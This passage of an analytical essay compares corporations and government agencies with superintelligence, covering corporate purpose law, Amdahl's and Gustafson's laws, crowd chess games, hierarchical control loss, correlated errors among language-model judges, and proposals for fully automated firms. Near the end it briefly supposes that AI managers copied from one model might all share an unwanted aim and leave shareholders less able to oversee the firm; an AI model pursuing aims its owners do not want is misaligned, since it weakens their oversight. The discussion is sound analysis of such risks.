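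In practice, companies may not always behave as if they had goals. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, a page from an online reference work covering AI alignment, describes companies as having "pseudo-goals", which they pursue only partly and inconsistently because their members have their own lives and interests. An executive may turn down a profitable plan for fear of personal liability. If a company had a rival's chief executive murdered, the company would get much of the gain, but the people who arranged it would risk prison. Companies also differ in how hard they fight to survive, and some behave as though their managers were too lazy to compete.

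Decision theorists have proved that an agent whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as though it were maximising the expected value of a single quantity. Arbital adds that companies do not meet these conditions. One condition is that preferences must not run in a circle, and a board can break it even if every director respects it. Suppose one director ranks three plans X, Y, Z, a second ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third ranks them Z, X, Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. Whichever plan the board adopts, a majority would have preferred another, and the result may depend on the order in which the chairman takes the votes.

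Individual people also fail the conditions, as Arbital acknowledges. Companies' failure to meet them therefore cannot show that companies are not agents, unless it shows the same about people. It is, however, strong evidence against the idea that a company maximises one thing.

### Whether corporations maximise profit

Many people would still say that companies have one aim, profit. The answer depends on whether the claim is about what companies say they are for, what the law requires of them or what they do.

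Companies' stated purposes change with fashion and are weak evidence of their aims. The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, declared from 1997 that corporations exist primarily to serve their shareholders. In 2019 it announced a commitment to deliver value to all "stakeholders", including workers, customers and suppliers as well as shareholders. Bainbridge (2020) finds in *Making Sense of the Business Roundtable's Reversal on Corporate Purpose* that most members nevertheless remained committed to shareholder value.

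The legal argument usually starts with *Dodge v. Ford*, a Michigan case of 1919. The Dodge brothers, shareholders in the Ford Motor Company, sued because Henry Ford was withholding special dividends. The court ordered a payment and stated that a business corporation exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders". Kuipers discusses this case alongside later ones from Delaware, whose law governs many large American companies. In 2010 a court there found that the founders of the website Craigslist had failed in their duty to a shareholder, eBay, by protecting the company's culture at the expense of its value to stockholders. But courts also apply the *business judgment rule*, which presumes that directors act in the company's best interests unless someone proves otherwise. In *Unocal*, in 1985, a Delaware court let a board resisting a takeover weigh the effects on creditors, customers,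 employees and the community. A year later, in *Revlon*, it held that once the sale of a company is inevitable, the directors must get shareholders the highest price.

Kuipers concludes that directors of a continuing business may lawfully consider other people's interests if they can justify doing so by the long-term value to shareholders. He relies partly on the legal scholar Lynn Stout, who argued in *Why We Should Stop Teaching Dodge v. Ford* that the famous sentence in that case was an offhand remark with no binding force. Stephen Bainbridge replied in *Why We Should Keep Teaching Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) that the court could not have ordered the dividend without it. He also quotes Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, who wrote that directors must make stockholder welfare their "sole end", within the limits of their legal discretion. Miller (2023),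 in *Delaware Law Requires Directors to Manage the Corporation*, reads even *Unocal* as confirming a duty to stockholders. By contrast, the U.S. Supreme Court remarked in *Hobby Lobby* that modern corporate law does not require companies to pursue profit at the expense of everything else, though its examples assume that the owners agree.

Bainbridge and Strine seem to have the stronger argument about the duty itself, at least for Delaware. In practice the duty matters less than one might expect, because it constrains the reasons directors give more than the choices they make. They can defend almost any decent act as good for shareholders eventually. Kuipers suggests that a company with farmland or coastal property could justify large investments against climate change in this way. *Changing Corporate Purpose* (2026) observes that no well-advised board should ever admit to having any other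 aim, and that courts step in only in the rare case where nothing but another aim could explain the decision.

Under a recent court ruling, a company has an aim that even its owners may not share. A shareholder of Meta argued that its directors should consider the harm Meta does to the rest of the economy, because most investors own a little of everything. The law firm Morris James (2024) calls this the "diversified investor model". The Delaware Court of Chancery rejected the argument in April 2024. Orrick's *Delaware Court Affirms Foundational Principle of Directors’ Fiduciary Duties* (2024), a note from the firm that defended Meta's directors, explains that directors have a duty to maximise the long-term value of the corporation they serve. Suppose that a lawful policy would add $10 billion to Meta's value and take $15 billion from other companies. An investor who owned 1 per cent of each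 company would lose $50 million, but the directors' duty would still favour the policy.

Company behaviour is harder to summarise. A firm that satisfices is not maximising anything, and the department store's pricing rules included no test of whether a different margin would have earned more. The department's cautious sales forecasts served the department, whether or not they helped the store. Kuipers expects competition to eliminate companies that fail to accumulate wealth. If he is right, the survivors will on average look like profit-seekers, but selection could produce that pattern even if many of them just happened to have profitable habits. This evidence fits "a company must make enough profit to continue, and its managers usually prefer more" better than "a company maximises profit".

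Hobby Lobby plainly has an aim besides profit. Its statement of purpose commits it to honouring God, and it closes its shops on Sundays although it could make money by opening them. But that aim belongs to the Green family, who own the company, and the Supreme Court protected it for their sake. A company with thousands of shareholders and a new chief executive every few years has no such family behind it, so if it keeps to one course for decades, the explanation has to include its budgets, bonus schemes and the earlier decisions its managers inherit.

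## How capable organisations are compared with a superintelligence

Another part of Premise 2 is that institutions outperform any of their members. They clearly do at some kinds of work, since nobody could decide a whole country's disability claims alone. But a superintelligence would have to meet a much higher standard, outperforming everyone in nearly every field. How close an organisation comes to that standard depends on the kind of work.

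### Three forms of superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), summarised in the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5*, distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind does, but much faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects working together, and is best at tasks that can be split into parts. A *quality superintelligence* can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, however long they take. Bostrom compares this with the gap between people and other animals.

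Organisations come closest to the collective form of superintelligence. According to AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI risk, a company can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once. But no number of employees could write an operating system in one minute, or play great chess at one second a move, which chess programs do easily. AISafety.info also argues that ten thousand average physicists working together would probably have failed to invent Einstein's theory of general relativity. Nobody can test this, so the example helps explain what "quality" means but doesn't prove that organisations lack it.

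### Work that divides and work that doesn't

According to Arbital, the best airliner Boeing can design is probably far better than the best any one of its engineers could design. One team works on the wings while another works on the electronics, and each needs to know only as much about the other's part as affects its own.

Suppose a company the size of Microsoft had needed to win at Go in 2010, when computers still played it badly. The company could have found the strongest player on its staff, but a committee of colleagues would not have improved that player's game by much, and the company would have lost to the world champion. In Go, every stone affects the value of the others, and nobody can work on move 80 until the opponent has played move 79. According to Arbital, business strategy resembles Go more than aircraft design, and companies are usually worse strategists than their smartest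 employee.

Computer engineers ran into this limit when they tried to speed up calculations by connecting many processors. Amdahl (1967), an engineer at IBM, estimated that 40 per cent of the instructions in ordinary computing were "housekeeping" that seemed to have to run in sequence. Even if engineers halved that share, he argued, extra processors could never make the whole job run more than about five times as fast. His paper contained no equation, but engineers now express the argument as Amdahl's law. If *p* is the share of the work that can be divided and *n* is the number of workers, then

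speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*)

If a project would take one person 1,000 days and colleagues can share 900 days of that work, then *p* = 0.9. A thousand workers would finish the shared part in 0.9 days, but the other 100 days of work would still have to be done in order. The project would take 100.9 days, a speed-up of about 9.9, and adding more workers could not raise the speed-up above 10.

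A worker who did every step a hundred times as fast would finish the project alone in ten days, because speed shortens the sequential part too. A thousand such workers would need about one day. *Superintelligence 5* suggests on these grounds that a fast mind can do anything a comparable group can, by doing the parts in turn, but that a group can't do everything a fast mind can. Groups benefit from having members who know different things and approach problems differently, but a single fast system could also try different approaches one after another.

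Bostrom expects that digital minds could be much faster than brains, since their components could be about ten million times as fast as neurons. Digital minds would not necessarily think ten million times as fast, because a program may need far more steps than a brain to reach the same conclusion.

Amdahl's law is less discouraging for organisations than it looks, because it assumes that the job stays the same size. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) reports on three physics simulations run on a 1,024-processor machine at Sandia National Laboratories. By Amdahl's formula, none of them should have run much more than 200 times as fast as on one processor, but Gustafson's team measured speed-ups of between 1,016 and 1,021. This is because people with a bigger machine give it a bigger problem, such as a finer grid, and nearly all the extra work can be divided among the processors.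 The table below compares a fixed job, in which a tenth of the work is sequential, with a growing job, in which the sequential part takes a tenth of the team's time.

| Workers | Speed-up on a fixed job | Work done in a fixed time, relative to one worker |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 90.1 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 900.1 |

Large organisations mostly use their size as Gustafson's law describes, to do more work in the same time rather than to finish each task sooner. If the Social Security Administration hires more examiners, it can decide more claims in a year, but each examiner still has to wait for the medical records before judging a claim. Amdahl's and Gustafson's laws also both leave out the overhead of coordination, including the information lost between layers of management.

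Engineers call the amount of work a system completes in a given time its *throughput*, and the time it takes to complete a single item its *latency*. Robert Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety, uses this distinction to compare companies with AI. A company's throughput can be far higher than any person's, but its latency cannot be lower than that of its slowest component, and its components are people. He compares this to sending a hard disk by post, which moves a large amount of data although the first byte takes days to arrive.

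An organisation can compensate for its slowness by planning ahead. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from Target, the American retail chain. An employee can step in at once, but no faster than any other person could. Target's extra intelligence as an organisation went into the staffing and procedures it set up months or years earlier. Planning ahead works for shoplifting, which is common and predictable, but fails when something new happens. Miles thinks companies are controllable largely because they react to new events so slowly that even governments can sometimes keep up with them.

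### Crowds against chess champions

A few public chess games have tested the comparison. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, the highest-rated player in the world, played a single game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who chose each of their moves by vote. The crowd had about a day and a half for each move. Four young players officially advised the voters, and one of them, fifteen-year-old Irina Krush, kept a growing record of everybody's analysis, including contributions from some Russian grandmasters. The voters followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th. Kasparov won in 62 moves over four months, and later wrote that he had never put so much effort into any other game.

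Arbital uses the result as evidence that a group does not play far above its best members. That is fair, but the crowd came closer to a draw than the result suggests. Computer analysis later proved that the position after 50 moves was a draw with best play. On move 54, three of the four advisers recommended moves that would have held the draw, but the voters chose the losing move recommended by the fourth, Krush.

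A larger crowd has since done better. The Chess.com writer TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* that in 2025 the crowd, with five coaches, drew with Carlsen, the world number one, after 32 moves over six weeks. They played a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row, so neither side could rely on memorised openings. On the fifth move, the crowd came within 700 votes of choosing a blunder that would have lost a piece. Other crowds have lost. Paul, in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world’s top chess player*, mentions that the former champion Viswanathan Anand beat about 70,000 people in 2024 and that Carlsen beat a team of his fellow Norwegians in 2014.

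On this record, a well-organised crowd, even one made up mostly of amateurs, can roughly match Carlsen, the best player alive. An ordinary chess program would beat both.

### Recognising the best idea

Miles has an explanation for results like these. When a task can't be divided, each member of a group can suggest an idea and the group can adopt the best one. The group will then do about as well as its best member, provided it can tell which idea is best.

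Miles illustrates the gain from adding people with a toy model in which the quality of one person's ideas follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. If a group always keeps its best idea, the average quality of that idea is about 131 for ten people, 150 for a hundred and 165 for a thousand. Miles's own simulation gave lower figures, about 125 for a hundred people and 135 for a thousand, but they level off in the same way. A group of a thousand does better than a typical member but no better than one member on an exceptionally good day, and each further gain of the same size requires many times more people.

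The model overestimates groups, as Miles points out. It assumes that people's ideas are independent, whereas colleagues with the same training tend to think of the same things. It also assumes that the group never misjudges an idea. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in history, with the help of a move that expert commentators first took for a mistake. An employee at a company of Go experts might have suggested that move, but the others would almost certainly have rejected it. Recognising a good idea is often easier than having one, and anyone can see that a rocket has exploded, but a manager needs much the same skill as the rocket's designer to predict the explosion from the blueprints.

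In 1972 the psychologist Ivan Steiner called such tasks *disjunctive*, meaning that the group succeeds if at least one member finds the answer and the group recognises it. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) gives a formula for the ideal case. If each of *N* members independently finds the answer with probability *p*, the group succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With *p* = 0.1 and thirty members, that is 96 per cent. But on average only three of the thirty will have the right answer, so if the others all make the same mistake, a vote will pick the wrong one. Teams of AI models have the same weakness. Both that paper and *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) found that such teams did not beat their strongest member on tasks of this kind.

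Miles's rule is a little too strict for people, because small groups sometimes beat their best member. The British Psychological Society describes a 2006 experiment by Patrick Laughlin and colleagues with puzzles in which letters stand for numbers. Groups of three did better than the best of three people working alone, but groups of four and five did no better than groups of three.

Abdullah Almaatouq, Duncan Watts and two colleagues studied how a task's complexity affects whether groups outperform individuals. Penn's Computational Social Science Lab explains their method in *Can we predict whether a team of interacting individuals will outperform...*. Participants assigned students to rooms under rules such as "A and J may not share a room", and the researchers made the problem harder by adding students, rooms and rules. Groups' solutions got worse as the problem got harder, but on the hardest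 version groups were as fast as their fastest member. The gain in speed more than made up for the worse solutions, so by the researchers' measure groups were more efficient than even the most efficient individual on the hardest version, though not on simple ones.

Some of the advantage probably comes from catching errors. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* reviews older experiments, including one from 1932 in which groups of four solved reasoning puzzles much more often than individuals did. On the puzzles that nobody solved, the suggestions that groups rejected were mostly wrong, and the person who rejected a suggestion was usually not the one who had made it. In a 1938 experiment, groups were better than individuals at solving crosswords but not at making them, perhaps because every word in a new crossword has to fit the others.

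These experiments used short puzzles, most of which had answers the group could check. They show that a small group can do somewhat better than its best member. None showed that the advantage keeps growing with the size of the group on work that one mind has to understand as a whole. For a company to become a superintelligence simply by hiring, the advantage would have to keep growing on such work.

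### The case for organisations

AI Impacts, a project that studies questions about the future of AI, describes human institutions as constructed intelligences that routinely outperform individuals. A hospital treats more kinds of illness than any doctor who works there. Members specialise and teach one another what took somebody years to discover, so together they know more than any one person could learn in a lifetime. Organisations can also outlive their members, whereas a brilliant individual's skill mostly disappears at death. Disability examiners, for example, still use tables that their predecessors introduced in 1979.

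The Go example also looks different in light of what happened after 2010. A company beat the world's best players by building AlphaGo, although it employed nobody who could beat them in person. Bostrom distinguishes what an intelligence can do directly from what it can do by first building something else. He thinks all three forms of superintelligence have the same *indirect* reach, because each could eventually produce the others. Organisations may share some of that reach. But AlphaGo took years of work, and it won because it had abilities its builders lacked. The example therefore supports both a high opinion of organisations and the view that an AI system can be a different sort of competitor.

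Some people expect a superintelligence to improve itself at an explosive rate. The usual argument is that a system clever enough to redesign itself becomes better at redesigning itself, and so on. This argument does not seem to require software, so it could also apply to organisations. AI Impacts lists it as an open question why no organisation has improved itself at such a rate, if organisations are so intelligent.

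Arbital argues that an organisation consists mostly of human brains, whose basic workings it cannot change. A company can train, promote and reorganise its staff, but attempts to improve its thinking often just produce more internal rules. Few companies adopt internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on matters such as whether a product will be ready on time, although these might give better forecasts. Arbital suggests that this is probably because managers find the results embarrassing. An AI system, by contrast, could change its own methods at a more basic level, or run more copies of itself as more computers became available.

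Science is an interesting test because it is perhaps the largest collective effort to think better. Phil Goetz, commenting on *Superintelligence 5*, reports that the number of significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. Goetz blames poor organisation and thinks the scientific community can't absorb most of what its members produce. A physicist replies that the easy discoveries have already been made. The first graphene experiment, which won a Nobel prize, needed little more than a flake of the material and some wires, while a publishable one a few years later needed several perfectly clean layers in exact alignment. Goetz's lists of advances are a rough measure, and both explanations fit them. Only Goetz's explanation implies that a better-organised collective would escape the decline. If the physicist is right, a superintelligence might face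 it too.

### What depends on the definition

Much of the disagreement about whether companies are superintelligent concerns the word. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. He excluded companies and the scientific community explicitly, because they are not intellects and are worse than one human brain at many things. Nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community", he observed. (People can now have one with a language model trained on much of what scientists have written, so breadth of knowledge no longer requires a committee.)

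Bostrom's 2014 definition of collective superintelligence also excludes companies. The EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* quotes it as requiring a system to vastly outstrip "any current cognitive system" across many very general domains. Existing organisations are current cognitive systems, so none of them could meet this standard, however capable. Bostrom accepts that present-day humanity might come close by the standards of the Pleistocene.

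Under a looser definition, a superintelligence only has to outperform every individual at some important task. Boeing meets this definition, and Miles notes that a pocket calculator does too.

A reply posted below the AI Impacts article proposes a stricter test. An ordinary player who sees a strong chess program make an odd move should assume that the move is good, and a superintelligence would deserve the same trust in all its decisions. Companies don't deserve that trust, since a company's share price commonly rises when it dismisses its chief executive, which suggests that many outsiders had already seen that keeping the executive was a mistake. AI Impacts answers that this kind of efficiency is relative, and that people can still learn from past attempts to restrain institutions more capable than themselves. This seems right, but it supports a weaker claim than "corporations are superintelligences".

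The factual differences remain under any definition. Organisations do far more work than any person and know far more. They react no faster than people, and on problems that one person has to understand as a whole, they do about as well as their best member or slightly better. The second half of premise 2 is therefore true of work that can be divided up, but doubtful for other work. AI systems don't have to follow the same pattern. They have proved theorems that the whole mathematical profession, including its best minds, had failed to prove despite having many years to try.

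## What human members cost an institution

Premise 3 is that institutions are slow and wasteful mainly because of the people in them. People take time, make mistakes, garble information as they pass it on, and look after their own interests. Software would not reduce these four problems equally, and institutions already have ways to limit some of them.

Delay is the most visible disadvantage of relying on people, but slow work causes only part of it. Suppose a disability claim takes 90 days. The examiner works on it for five hours, but it waits 40 days for the examiner and another 50 for hospital records. An examiner who worked a hundred times as fast would save less than five hours on the file itself, but would almost eliminate the 40-day wait by finishing everyone else's files sooner too. The claim would still take about 50 days. Software might speed up the hospital as well, but it can't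 shorten the weeks that the law gives an applicant to appeal.

Maestas and colleagues estimated that the choice of first examiner determined the result for 23 per cent of applicants. If two examiners would give opposite answers on the same file, at least one is wrong, unless the rules allow either answer.

### Information lost between layers

The psychologist Frederic Bartlett had people retell a passage or redraw a picture in a chain, each working only from the previous person's version. After eighteen copies, a drawing of an owl had become a recognisable cat. Names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings, yet people could be quite satisfied that they had kept everything important.

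In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967), the economist Oliver Williamson argued that large organisations depend on chains of this kind, since reports travel up and instructions travel down through several layers. He defined *a* as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. An organisation with *n* levels has *n* − 1 hand-offs between them. If *a* is the same at each hand-off, and nothing lost on the way ever comes back, then

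share of the top manager's intentions that survives = *a*^(*n* − 1)

If every manager in the chain is 90 per cent reliable (*a* = 0.9), about 59 per cent (0.9^5) of what the top manager wanted gets done after five hand-offs.

Williamson used this "control loss" to explain why firms do not grow forever. If each manager supervises ten people, five hand-offs reach 100,000 workers at the bottom. Another level would multiply the wage bill by ten but useful output only by nine, so wages per unit of output would rise by about 11 per cent. With enough levels, wages would use up the profit. A firm could have fewer levels if each manager supervised more people, but managers would have less time for each subordinate, and *a* would probably fall.

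In *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015) conclude from a simulation that every organisation must eventually become uncontrollable, even in a stable environment. They assume that whatever is lost as instructions pass down an organisation is never recovered. This seems reasonable to them because managers further down are unlikely to correct an instruction that the first manager garbled. Long-lived ministries suggest that an organisation can take a very long time to become uncontrollable.

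One reason may be that organisations do not rely on a single chain of command. *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* simulates several remedies in organisations with 3 to 11 levels, including a second hierarchy, mentoring and stronger ties between managers and subordinates. A second route could help because, if two independent routes each deliver 59 per cent of instructions, 83 per cent arrive by at least one of them.

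### Private interests

Williamson's control loss occurs even when everybody wants the same thing, and it gets worse when they do not. Economists speak of a *principal-agent problem* when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, to act on its behalf, and the agent knows more about the work and has different aims. The department store's cautious sales forecasts were a mild case.

Better communication does not solve this problem, because a subordinate can send a false report through a perfect channel. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi give examples from China in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Under Mao, provincial statistics systematically exaggerated the harvest, the central authorities took crops based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved to death. More recently, senior officials have rewarded or sidelined provincial administrators according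 to figures such as economic growth. The administrators have responded by manipulating the figures, so their superiors have looked for ones that are harder to manipulate.

### Reliable wholes from unreliable parts

These drawbacks do not simply add up across the whole institution. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann showed how to build a reliable machine from unreliable components. One method was to have three components do the same job and accept the majority's answer.

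The same arithmetic applies to three judges who each err with probability *p*, independently of one another. The majority is wrong if exactly two of them err, which has probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*), or if all three do, which has probability *p*³. The total is

3*p*² − 2*p*³

If three judges each err 10 per cent of the time, independently of one another, their majority errs 2.8 per cent of the time. A majority of nine such judges errs only about 0.09 per cent of the time. More generally, if voters are independent and better than chance, adding more of them brings the majority's chance of being right ever closer to 100 per cent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, traces this result to the French philosopher Condorcet, who published it in 1785.

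Von Neumann also allowed for failures in the part that counts the votes. If a clerk misrecords the three judges' verdict 1 per cent of the time, the overall error rate rises from 2.8 to 3.7 per cent, and adding judges cannot bring it below 1 per cent.

An institution can be less fallible than its officials if they check one another's work, which is why appeal courts sit in panels and accountants check one another's books. An institution that pays three people to decide each case makes fewer mistakes but has a larger wage bill, so some of what looks like bureaucratic waste is spending on accuracy. AI could make such checks much cheaper, because a second or third copy of a program costs little to run, but whether the extra copies are worth having depends on how independent they are of one another.

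Suppose that each of three judges has an error rate of *p*, and that all three share a single judgement in a fraction *r* of cases and judge independently in the rest. The majority's error rate is then *rp* + (1 − *r*)(3*p*² − 2*p*³). With *p* = 0.1, it rises from 2.8 per cent when *r* = 0 to 6.4 per cent when *r* = 0.5. When *r* = 1 it is 10 per cent, the same as for a single judge.

### Shared mistakes in AI models

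Copies of one AI model can come close to that worst case. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked fifteen fairly small models questions that can only be answered by rough estimation, and averaged the answers of up to thirty copies of each. If the copies' errors had been independent and centred on the truth, averaging thirty answers would have cut the error by 74 to 79 per cent. The median cut was 1.7 per cent, because the copies' answers varied at random around the same wrong answer.

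Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. Each was right about 92 per cent of the time. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been wrong in roughly 2 per cent of cases. It was wrong in 6.7 per cent, hardly better than one model alone. The three made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

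Statisticians convert such correlations into an equivalent number of independent judges. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, the group carries about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent judges. However large the group, this equivalent number cannot exceed 1/*ρ*. It measures how much evidence the votes contain but does not predict how accurate the majority will be.

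*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) cites a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between the errors of people forecasting the same events. It measured a correlation of 0.77 for three older language models. The last column of the table is 1/*ρ*.

| Who gives the answers | Average correlation of errors | Upper limit in independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one small model (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 0.91 | 1.1 |
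| Three older models forecasting events (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*) | 0.77 | 1.3 |
| Three leading models from different companies (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| Nine models judging how two sentences relate (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.6 |
| Human forecasters (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*) | 0.1 to 0.3 | 3.3 to 10 |

The tasks differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The human figures also come from crowds of forecasters, and officials who trained together and fill in the same forms probably share more of their mistakes than strangers do.

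Making models more accurate does not obviously stop them from making the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the others often outvoted it.

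Average correlations between models can also understate how often they all fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models the same 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2 per cent, about two and a half times as many as predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. But across 62 tasks in *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the errors of Claude and Gemini had a correlation of only 0.12, while eight other models averaged 0.90 with one another. An institution that wanted independent AI judges would have to test for independence, because buying from several suppliers doesn't guarantee it.

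A single AI system that errs 2 per cent of the time makes fewer mistakes than three human judges who together err 2.8 per cent of the time. On a million claims, it would make 20,000 mistakes instead of 28,000. But if every office used that system, most of the 20,000 might affect one kind of claimant, and an appeal to another copy would probably repeat the mistake. Human errors are easier to catch on appeal when the next official doesn't share them.

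### The case for automated firms and agencies

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, argues in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025) that people underestimate AI's collective advantages because they think about how clever a single system will be. He imagines a company in which AI does all the work, including management. In his example, Google could replace its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The copies would review every piece of code and handle every negotiation according to one plan. A central "mega-Sundar" would send out specialised copies and absorb what they learned.

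This firm would avoid all four problems. Copies would work fast and in parallel, so there would be no queues. The firm could copy its most skilled workers, which should mean fewer mistakes. Copies could exchange their internal representations directly instead of putting them into words, so Patel expects "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". And because they would all pursue the company's profit, there would be no principal-agent problem inside the firm. In Williamson's terms, *a* would be close to 1. At *a* = 0.999, five hand-offs preserve 99.5 per cent of what the leadership intended, and the firm would need fewer hand-offs if each AI manager had time for a thousand subordinates.

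Patel gives only a 25 per cent chance that this roughly describes future AI firms. According to a footnote to the essay, AI firms may want to keep some friction in communication, because having to put a thought into a few words forces people to work out what matters in it.

Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Seb Krier made a more cautious case about government in 2025. Farrell and Shalizi quote two designs from it. In one, a single vast AI system does all of an agency's work, starts new lines of work and moves information wherever it is needed. This addresses the problem Simon saw in the limits of human minds. The other keeps Weber's offices but fills them with AI agents that weigh trade-offs dispassionately and treat similar cases alike. Bullock and his co-authors accept that such a state could be harder to understand, drift from what society wants and threaten individual liberty.

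In March 2025, the policy writer Dean Ball described why AI agents would appeal to leaders. He wrote that an executive's orders lose some fidelity at each link in the chain of command, but that executives will soon be able to say "jump" and have millions of AI agents answer "how high?". Ball joined the White House shortly afterward and became the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

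### Goals that share no measure

Farrell and Shalizi reply that this case rests on a mistaken view of what bureaucracies do, in which leaders have a plan and the lower levels distort it. They argue that much of an official's work is choosing between goals that no common unit can measure. They take two American examples from a textbook that Simon wrote with two colleagues. The Work Projects Administration, which gave public jobs to the unemployed during the Depression, had to choose between stimulating the economy and helping people immediately. In the Second World War, the War Production Board had to balance military and civilian needs.

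Farrell and Shalizi quote the computer scientist Benjamin Recht as saying that "you can't optimize a trade-off". Suppose an agency can spend its budget on either of two programmes. Programme A creates 50,000 immediate jobs and $120 million of orders for industry, while Programme B creates 30,000 immediate jobs and $180 million of orders. A is better only if an immediate job is worth more than $3,000 of orders. A more capable analyst could improve the forecasts, find the $3,000 threshold or even discover a programme that creates more jobs and more orders than either. But once no such programme remains, somebody has to decide how much a job is worth, and data about the programmes can't settle that.

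Farrell and Shalizi think choices between competing goals recur at every level of an institution. If so, a president or a board cannot make the choice once and leave the rest to AI. When an agency is told to help the unemployed without neglecting the wider economy, a regional office still has to choose between a road and a school, and the local manager has to choose whom to hire first. They regard these as political problems that better components do not settle. An agency could ask a language model to balance the goals, but it would have no general way to measure how well the model had done or to improve it.

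Even when an agency has a number to aim for, that number may be a poor substitute for the goal. One example given is of researchers at Netflix who tried to train systems to make good art by maximising the hours people spend watching.

A departure from the leader's plan is not necessarily a loss. A local official may know something that headquarters does not and adapt a policy so that it works. This counts as lost control in Williamson's *a*, just as a misunderstanding does. An organisation with no lost control (*a* = 1) would therefore carry out the leader's mistakes as faithfully as the rest of the plan.

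Farrell and Shalizi expect AI to help with many ordinary tasks. The American armed services use different words for the same things, which causes enough trouble that the Defense Department runs a terminology programme. Language models translate between such jargons very well. They could also combine records from a field office in Nebraska with statistics from Florida that nobody in Washington would have thought to connect.

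### Costs that automation would leave

Their main objection does not apply to three of the problems. An agency that cannot say how much a job is worth can still answer letters faster, make fewer arithmetic mistakes and pass on its instructions accurately. The case for automation largely holds for these three, subject to the reservation about shared errors.

The cost of members' private interests is harder to judge. An AI manager has no career to protect and would not build an empire to raise its salary, but it might have other aims that the firm's owners do not want. Harré (2025) argues in *From Firms to Computation* that firms face the same problem with all their semi-autonomous members, human or algorithmic, because they have to make each one serve the organisation's objectives. If every manager is a copy of one model, they would all share any unwanted aim that the model has. Patel concedes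 that one principal-agent problem would get worse, because the AI managers would know everything about the company while outside shareholders would know no more than they do now.

Outsiders would still have reasons to deceive an automated institution. Farrell and Shalizi expect Chinese officials to write flattering documents for any AI system that reports on them. Replacing those officials would end that practice, but companies and claimants would still slant what they submit.

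Some of what people blame on bureaucrats comes from society's conflicting demands on them. A planning office that must protect a wetland and approve new housing will disappoint somebody however quickly it works. Even a superintelligence that could predict every consequence of each choice would need to know how much the wetland is worth compared with the housing.

But the argument doesn't show that people have to make these choices. Human officials have no objective way to weigh jobs against orders either, and nobody can measure how well they do it. They settle for something acceptable, and an AI system could do the same, perhaps after studying thousands of earlier decisions or asking the people affected. It could not make the choice a technical one. Some conflicts inside institutions also come from the members themselves. When the Air Force and the Navy fight over money, they disagree partly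 about how to defend the country and partly about each service's own budget. Automation might remove the disagreement about budgets.

Farrell and Shalizi make other arguments that do depend on the limits of AI systems, and these have held up less well. They argue that language models become incoherent as they reason for longer, and that larger models won't easily fix this. But AI systems have proved theorems that required long, coherent reasoning. They also argue that AI will handle unusual claimants badly, because statistical models give up accuracy in rare cases for accuracy in common ones. But this only shows that a model does worse on rare cases than on common ones, not that it does worse on rare cases than an overworked official would.

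There is more evidence for a related worry, that models may give no sign when a task is beyond their ability. When all nine of Kohli's model judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never all have been wrong together. Several of those models are now old, but the three leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested in 2026 also tended to fail together.

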